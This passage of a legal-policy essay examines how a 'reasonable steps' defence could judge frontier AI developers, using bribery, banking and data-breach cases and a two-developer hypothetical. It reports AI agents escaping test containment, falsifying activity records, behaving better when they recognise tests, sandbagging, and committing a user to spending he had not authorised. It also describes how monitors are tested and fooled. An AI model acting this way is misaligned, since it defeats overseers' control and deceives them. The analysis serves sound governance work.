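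A reasonable-steps defence can still work despite *LabMD*. That case concerned an order governing one company's future conduct, whereas courts routinely judge past conduct by a standard of reasonable care. The ruling matters more after a conviction. Under Slabe's proposal, a court could put a developer on probation with a supervised compliance programme, but following *LabMD*, it would need to specify what the programme had to contain. The FTC responded to the ruling by listing particular safeguards in its later orders and requiring outside assessors to support their conclusions with evidence instead of relying on management's word.

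Ohio chose a more predictable approach in the same year. Its Data Protection Act gives a company a defence to civil claims that its poor security led to a data breach. The company must prove that it maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed standard. The list includes the ISO 27000 family and several frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. If the standard changes, the company has a year to adapt.

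A company in Ohio can therefore find out in advance what to do, and has a reason to do it even though the Act makes no standard compulsory. The programme can also vary with the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its information, so a dental practice does not need the same controls as a bank.

A law like Ohio's still leaves room for argument about what is reasonable. Capita fell short of ISO 27001 despite its accreditation. If it had relied on such a law, a court would still have had to decide whether Capita had complied with its own programme and whether that programme conformed closely enough to the standard. These questions are narrower than whether its security was reasonable, but a certificate would not have answered them.

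The greater loss is that a company can ignore a danger the standard omits. Suppose a security team learns of a new attack method in March, but the standard won't cover it until the following year. Under an open-ended duty of reasonable care, the company would probably have to respond at once. In Ohio, it might do nothing and keep its defence. This problem would be more serious for AI. A list of precautions written in 2025 could easily have omitted a check on whether 1,200 agents in a test could leave each other messages. Specialists have also revised cybersecurity standards over many years, whereas any scheme for certifying AI developers would have to rely on much newer standards.

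### Testing whether a programme works

The US Justice Department tries to avoid both a fixed list and blind trust. The last of its three criteria for judging a compliance programme is whether it works in practice. Since at least 2008, the department has instructed prosecutors to check whether a programme is a mere "paper program". Chen wrote a longer list of questions for them, which the department published in 2017 and has revised several times. One is whether compliance concerns have ever led the company to stop or change a deal. To show that they have, a company needs an example rather than a policy. Ultra, which paid Golden Way despite its own staff's doubts, would have struggled to find one in Oman.

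The department warned that its questions were not a checklist, but Soltes saw companies treat them as a manual, preparing an answer to each one and selecting the data that made their programmes look good. The questions therefore work only if a prosecutor has the time and knowledge to challenge the answers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018) notes that managers also find it hard to judge what their companies gain from spending on compliance.

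The Justice Department accepts that misconduct alone does not prove that a programme was ineffective. This partly answers McNeill's objection, although a prosecutor who knows that misconduct occurred may still find it difficult to judge the programme fairly.

**Outcome measures** can make compliance harder to fake. Chen and Soltes recommend starting with each precaution's purpose. A hotline should help a company discover wrongdoing early, so the company could arrange secret test calls, measure how quickly staff respond and ask employees whether they would feel safe using it. The number of calls is ambiguous on its own, because a rise could mean more wrongdoing or more trust in the hotline. A company should also test employees both before and after a course, or it may credit the course with knowledge they already had.

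A frontier developer has a harder task, because it cannot wait to count catastrophes. It could instead plant harmless imitation break-ins among its agents' records and see how many its monitors catch. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its new monitors on records of past incidents and found that one monitor missed the Mythos 5 break-in. That result is more informative than a statement that monitoring is in place. But if staff know which imitations to expect, they can adjust the monitors to catch those and little else, so the tests have to keep changing.

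**Independent testing** reduces a company's freedom to choose its own measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. The auditors would set their own criteria instead of simply checking the company's. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

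One proposed framework for auditing AI developers has four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and auditors at the lower levels still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, but the third and fourth are not yet feasible. A court should therefore ask what an auditor was able to see before giving weight to a favourable report.

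The Nimrod case shows that hiring an independent adviser is not enough if the adviser does not do the work. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want rules to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. No one has yet tried the full scheme, and some of the contributors work for organisations that already test frontier models and could gain business from the scheme. Auditors would also compare developers with the industry's best practices. If those practices were popular but ineffective, the problem Edelman identified could recur.

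**Guidance without a safe harbour** is the British government's main answer to box-ticking. Following the Home Office's fraud guidance does not guarantee a defence, so a company has a reason to keep looking for risks particular to its business. In *The UK Bribery Act 2010 Offence of Failure to Prevent Bribery*, Cowton and Smith (2025) compared the similar guidance on bribery with its equivalents abroad. They found it useful but thought companies could get significantly better advice by also drawing on other sources. They did not measure whether the guidance led companies to prevent more bribery.

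Withholding a safe harbour can also encourage companies to buy whatever their lawyers and competitors recommend, because they do not know what will be enough. The US Supreme Court did not give employers a safe harbour for harassment in 1998 either, but lower courts came close to creating one by accepting policies without examining them.

Some American judges have examined how employers applied their policies in practice. Krieger and colleagues give the example of *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), in which a woman said that her employer had refused to promote her because of her sex. The employer cited its rule against employing relatives, since her husband also worked there. The court found that the employer had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked for the company, and had not mentioned it to her until she complained. Her promotion would not have broken the rule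 as written, and she won. A statute on AI could require courts to make this kind of inquiry, as the CJEU did for data security when it told national courts to examine the practical effect of a controller's measures.

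## What the defence could require of a frontier developer

The bribery, banking and data-protection cases are the best available guide to what a court could look for if it examined the practical effect of a developer's precautions, although those cases arose under different laws.

| Case | Wording | Who had to prove it | Who decided | What went wrong | What the decision-maker accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
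| Skansen | Adequate procedures | Company | Jury, without reasons | No bribery policy, training or responsible person | Nothing: the defence failed |
| Ultra | Adequate procedures | Company, which conceded the point | Judge, approving a settlement | No formal risk assessment; late or missing approvals; outdated risk index | Later reforms, as a reason to settle |
| Pottage | Reasonable steps | Regulator | Tribunal, with reasons | Serious flaws in the bank's controls | Dealing with each problem as it arose; relying on specialists who saw no wider one |
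| Abarca (TSB) | Reasonable steps | Regulator | Regulator, after a settlement | Unchecked assurances from a supplier | Nothing that made up for the missing checks |
| NAP | Appropriate measures | Organisation, in compensation claims | EU court, on the law only | Left to the Bulgarian courts | A successful attack does not by itself prove poor security |
| Capita | Appropriate measures | Regulator, but the company had to be able to demonstrate compliance | Regulator, after a settlement | Slow response to an alert; no sharing of test findings | A company cannot test every system |
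| Australian Clinical Labs | Reasonable steps in the circumstances | Regulator | Court, on agreed facts | Weak inherited systems; reliance on a contractor's thin investigation | A company need not find the best possible steps |

In several of these cases, someone already had information pointing to the problem, but nobody acted on it in time. Ultra's company secretary had asked about the Omani partner, Abarca knew his supplier's tests were unfinished, and Capita's testers had reported the same weakness three times. Pottage won largely because the reports he received did not clearly indicate the wider flaws. According to JD Supra, the tribunal required clear evidence that the regulator could reasonably have expected more of him.

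The regimes differ most when there is little evidence. A gap in the records hurt Skansen, which had to prove its defence, but a similar gap helped Pottage. The consequences also range from a conviction to a fine or an award of compensation. A developer therefore cannot assume that the steps Pottage took would satisfy a jury if the developer had to prove them.

Only Skansen and Pottage contested the facts until a decision, and none of the organisations in the table is known to have met the burden of proof. We therefore know much more about which failings lose a case than about which precautions would be enough. The nine requirements below are inferred from those failings. No court has applied them to an AI developer, and a court might excuse a developer for missing one or two if it judged the developer's steps as a whole.

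### Nine requirements and the evidence for them

#### 1. A risk assessment for the particular model

Ultra never formally assessed the bribery risks of its agents and joint ventures, and its policy on agents was generic. A safety framework can also be too generic, because it applies to every frontier model a developer builds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such frameworks with safety cases, each of which covers one system in one setting.

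The assessment should cover what the model can do with its tools as well as what it knows. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs to sponsor the event. A test of the model's knowledge would not have revealed this risk. The developer needed to assess what the agent could commit its user to, and to reassess it whenever it gave the agent a new tool.

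The best evidence would be a dated assessment that changed what the developer did, such as one that led it to add a spending limit before release. Existing frameworks differ in which risks they cover. When METR compared twelve of them in December 2025, most covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only some covered models that deceive their developers. Meta's and G42's covered only cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. A developer with a framework like theirs would need a separate assessment of the risk that its agents break out of a test.

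#### 2. Thresholds that still distinguish between models

A capability threshold is useful only while its test can distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 80 of 100 hard biology problems. If one model solves 97 and its successor solves 98, the developer can't tell from the scores whether the successor is slightly or vastly more capable. The developer needs a harder test to decide whether its safeguards are still strong enough.

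The EU's Code of Practice partly deals with this by requiring signatories, in the measure that METR quotes, to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. All twelve frameworks also describe how the developer will update them, but an update can weaken a threshold as well as fix it.

The developer should therefore record the reason for each change and the result of a simple check. It can run older models through the new test to see whether those it previously classed as dangerous still count as dangerous. Running the same check on countries would have revealed Ultra's error with the corruption index.

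#### 3. A launch decision based on checked evidence

TSB's board received a 972-page memorandum but not the important letter from the supplier. A good safety case would make such an omission easier to spot. Its writer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise, setting out the safety objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues stress that the developer must show compliance with a framework and also explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release. The American state laws do not require that explanation.

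The people approving the launch need to know how much the tests can prove. If a model completes 500 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (3 divided by the number of trials). At 100,000 uses a day, that would allow up to about 600 failures daily.

Decision-makers also need to understand the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a polished safety case no longer shows that anyone understands it, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents. The paper proposes that decision-makers show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case, reason about it, and use it to make predictions. Each would also list what they do not understand and say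 whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on anyone.

A court could learn more from the questions executives asked before a launch and the answers they received than from their signatures. It should also find out who chose the tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give outside assessors confidential information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

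#### 4. Containment checks before dangerous tests

OpenAI's agents escaped partly through flaws that nobody knew about, whereas Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that nobody had checked. Checking a connection takes minutes, even though a developer cannot rule out every unknown flaw. Before each dangerous test, and again after any repair, someone who did not build the environment should try to reach the internet from inside it. The evidence would be a log of the routes they tried, the results and the times.

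METR's comparison of frameworks has no heading for this precaution. The closest heading is model weight security, which 11 of the 12 frameworks cover, but that mainly aims to keep thieves out. Outside auditors with access to a developer's internal systems could check both precautions.

#### 5. Alerts answered in time

Capita had a sensible target for answering alerts and usually missed it. A developer should be able to produce monthly figures showing how many serious alerts it received, how many its staff answered in time, and how many staged break-ins its monitors caught.

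The developer also needs to justify the target. If an agent can copy a customer database in 20 minutes, a one-hour target is too slow even if staff always meet it. When Barrett and colleagues drafted a safety case for a coding agent at a fictional robotics company, they raised the delay between detection and response as one of several timing problems. Another was that faulty code might already be in shipped products, and stopping the agent would not remove it.

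#### 6. An executive with power to stop the work

Skansen had nobody responsible for preventing bribery. TSB had named Abarca as the owner of the migration risk, but he still did not make the necessary checks. An AI developer should therefore be able to show that its named executive has written authority to halt training, testing or a release without permission from whoever is responsible for the launch date. Ultra's new compliance chief reports directly to the board, according to Hilliard, which should make the chief harder for project managers to overrule.

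All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include some form of accountability, and nine state conditions for halting a release. These commitments do not show that anyone could stop an agent outside working hours. Records of drills would be evidence of this, particularly if on-call staff were able to pause an agent themselves while trying to reach the executive.

#### 7. Checks on suppliers' claims

The Prudential Regulation Authority faulted Abarca for relying on a supplier's assurances without checking them. For an AI developer, the supplier might be a company that builds test environments or searches for ways around a model's safeguards. The developer should obtain the full results with their caveats and repeat a sample of the tests itself. If it repeated 20 of 400 tests and got different results in five, it would have good reason to delay the launch.

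Frontier developers are also suppliers to other businesses. Barrett and colleagues point out that a business building a product on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently provide one. A developer that did would be in a stronger position to argue that its customer had used the model carelessly.

#### 8. Records made at the time

Skansen had few records of its efforts to build an honest culture. CMS, which defended it, advises companies to write a short note after a conversation about compliance, or at least make a calendar entry detailed enough to show what was discussed. This takes very little effort and helps a company most when the people involved have left.

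When an agent causes harm, Yao thinks the main evidence should be the log of its actions and its exchanges with the user, because a court can use the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Such a log matters more in California, where a statute, AB 316, prevents developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself. The agent must also be unable to alter the log, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their activity records.

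A correctly dated record can still be false. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Ultra Statement of Facts* describes two letters from October 2016 that presented two of Ultra's Algerian contacts as airport engineers on monthly salaries. The letters were meant to satisfy a bank's compliance staff, and the SFO and Ultra agree that one can infer that the jobs were false. An auditor should therefore check important documents against evidence that the people who wrote them did not control, such as system logs or payment data.

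#### 9. Repairs after near misses

Every group of services that TSB moved early ran into problems, yet the bank never formally reassessed its supplier. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a similar habit in Japan's nuclear industry, whose system of governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

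A developer could help show that it took reasonable steps by keeping a list of near misses. Each entry would record the person responsible for the repair, the deadline, the result of a retest, and any other products with the same weakness. A very short list should worry a court, because a company that tests powerful agents and finds no near misses is probably not looking hard enough. Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident immediately trigger a new outside review, whereas under Illinois's yearly audit, an auditor might not see the problem for months.

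### When the whole industry falls short

If every frontier developer neglected the same precaution, one of them might argue in court that it did everything its competitors did.

Since the negligence case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), American courts have rejected the argument that following common industry practice is enough to show reasonable care. Two barges carrying coal sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Kierans and colleagues explain that the decision depended on the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

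In a later case, Hand expressed this comparison as a formula. A defendant is careless to omit a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a check on a test environment costs £2,000 and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in that would cost £5 million. The expected loss is £5,000, so the developer should make the check even if no competitor does.

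The formula is less helpful when no reliable precaution exists. A tug owner in 1928 could buy a radio, but developers today have no dependable way to prove that a highly capable model will not deceive them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. Even in older industries, there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, though most practitioners think they work. A developer could fairly argue that a court should not convict it for failing to use a method that nobody had invented.

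However, the developer could still have given the model fewer permissions, released it to a smaller group or waited. *The T.J. Hooper* supports treating these as precautions even if nobody in the industry used them, because they were available. A statute could name restricted release and delay among the steps a court must consider.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model might behave better because it is being tested, unlike a bank's computer system during an audit. Models can detect signs of a test, such as an oddly convenient password or a company with no history. If a model behaves well only when it detects such signs, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

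Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials. The model recognises 800 of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It breaks into a system in 10 of the other 200. The developer reports a failure rate of 1 per cent, but the rate when the model did not recognise a test was 5 per cent, which may be closer to how it will behave with customers. More trials of the same kind would make the 1 per cent figure more precise, but it might still understate how often the model would fail with customers.

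Capability tests have a similar problem if a model performs below its ability. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities. Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

This weakens the evidence for several of the nine requirements, especially the launch decision. A developer could build tests from records of real use and report separately the trials in which the model mentioned being tested. Neither step is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The stronger response is to rely less on the model's behaviour. A sealed environment, a limit on payments or a monitor that blocks certain actions can work whether or not the model believes it is being watched, although the July escapes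 show that a capable model may attack those barriers too.

A court should give little weight to a long run of good test results if the developer did not consider whether the model could recognise the tests. The results would still have some value, because they help rule out a model that fails even the tests it recognises, which would clearly be unsafe.

### When the harm is too large to punish

Regulators fined TSB and Capita amounts that both companies could pay. A penalty imposed after an AI disaster that killed a million people could not do much, because the developer could not pay for the damage and the threat of an unpayable fine would add little to the threat of bankruptcy.

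Hand's formula is not much help here either, because experts might disagree about the probability of harm by a factor of a thousand. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million, and a month's delay that cost $80 million and removed the risk would be worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is only $100,000, and the same delay would cost 800 times as much as the expected loss it removed. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative safety objective of less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and no practical number of trials could establish that a model meets it.

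For some models, the only reasonable step may be not to train or release them. Eight of the frameworks in METR's survey state conditions for halting development, so several developers accept this in principle. A developer that met one of its own conditions and continued anyway would find it very hard to establish the defence. The case is harder to judge if a developer never wrote such a condition, or set it so high that no model would meet it. A court could treat that as a failure to assess the risk, but it would rule only after the disaster had happened.

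As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the cap does not limit the damage itself. Plants also need a licence to operate, so the government does not depend on the threat of liability to keep them safe. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. This might attract developers, but it would also weaken their reason to guard against the largest disasters unless the certifier was strict.

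A reasonable-steps defence could still be useful alongside a rule requiring approval before release. Most incidents will be far smaller than a catastrophe, and a developer that has to account for its near misses and £2 million accidents will have practice in finding the weaknesses that could cause a larger accident. The approving body could also use the same evidence before release that a court would examine after an accident.

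### Two developers and one incident

Suppose two developers, Larch and Rowan, sell agents that maintain company databases. The law makes a developer liable for serious damage its agents cause unless it proves that it took reasonable steps.

| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 90 pages, reviewed on time | 15 pages, reviewed two months late |
| Training records | Complete | A third missing |
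| Yearly audit | No departures from the framework | Late review and missing records |
| Hacking test | Same 40 tasks for three years | Harder tasks since the spring |
| Serious alerts answered within 30 minutes | 24 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Planted break-ins detected | Never tried | 46 of 50 |
| Who can stop an agent | Head of product, in office hours | Any on-call engineer |

Larch's framework requires a monitor that can block an agent's actions if a new model solves at least five more hacking tasks than the previous one. The previous model solved 38 of the 40 tasks and the new one solved all 40. Because the gain was only two tasks, Larch classed the new model as no more dangerous and kept its old monitor, which can only raise alerts. No new model could have met the threshold, because the previous one had left only two tasks unsolved.

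Rowan noticed that its models were solving almost every task and commissioned 60 harder ones. Its previous model solved 22 of these and its new model solved 41, so Rowan installed a monitor that can block actions.

At 02:10 one night, an agent from each developer is tidying a freight company's records. Each agent finds a password for a port operator's network, logs in and starts deleting bookings that look like duplicates. Rowan's monitor does not block the login, because the password is genuine, but both developers' monitors raise an alert at 02:14. Rowan's on-call engineer stops its agent at 02:31, after £200,000 of damage. Larch's staff read their alert at 07:50 and reach the head of product at 08:20. By then, the port has lost £6 million.

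A law like California's penalises developers for departing from their own frameworks. Larch has complied with such a law, but Rowan has breached it by reviewing its framework late.

Larch's reasonable-steps defence would probably fail. Its documents are genuine and complete, but they show that its threshold could never work and that its staff missed the target for three alerts in four. Larch could point to the clean audit, but the auditor checked only whether Larch had followed the framework. Larch might also argue that a blocking monitor would have let the agent in, as Rowan's did, but that would not explain why nobody with the power to stop the agent was on duty.

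Rowan has a good chance of succeeding, though the prosecutor would ask awkward questions about why the agent could use a password that nobody had given it and what Rowan did about the four planted break-ins that its monitor missed. If one of those break-ins involved a genuine password and Rowan did nothing, the defence might fail. The missing training records matter less, because the engineer on duty knew what to do. If the law required *all* reasonable steps, Rowan could lose simply because it would have been cheap to stop agents from using passwords they came across.

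The size of the loss should not decide whether a developer took reasonable steps. Suppose Larch's incident had happened at ten in the morning, when the head of product was at her desk and stopped the agent in five minutes. Suppose also that Rowan's monitor had missed the break-in and its agent had run until breakfast. Rowan would then have caused the larger loss, even though its precautions were better. A court following Pottage would have to judge those precautions by what Rowan knew at the time.

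Rowan's case depends on its records. If Rowan had planted the same 50 break-ins and answered the same alerts but kept none of the results, its agents would have been just as safe, but it would probably have lost. A dated spreadsheet of the tests and response times could have changed that outcome.
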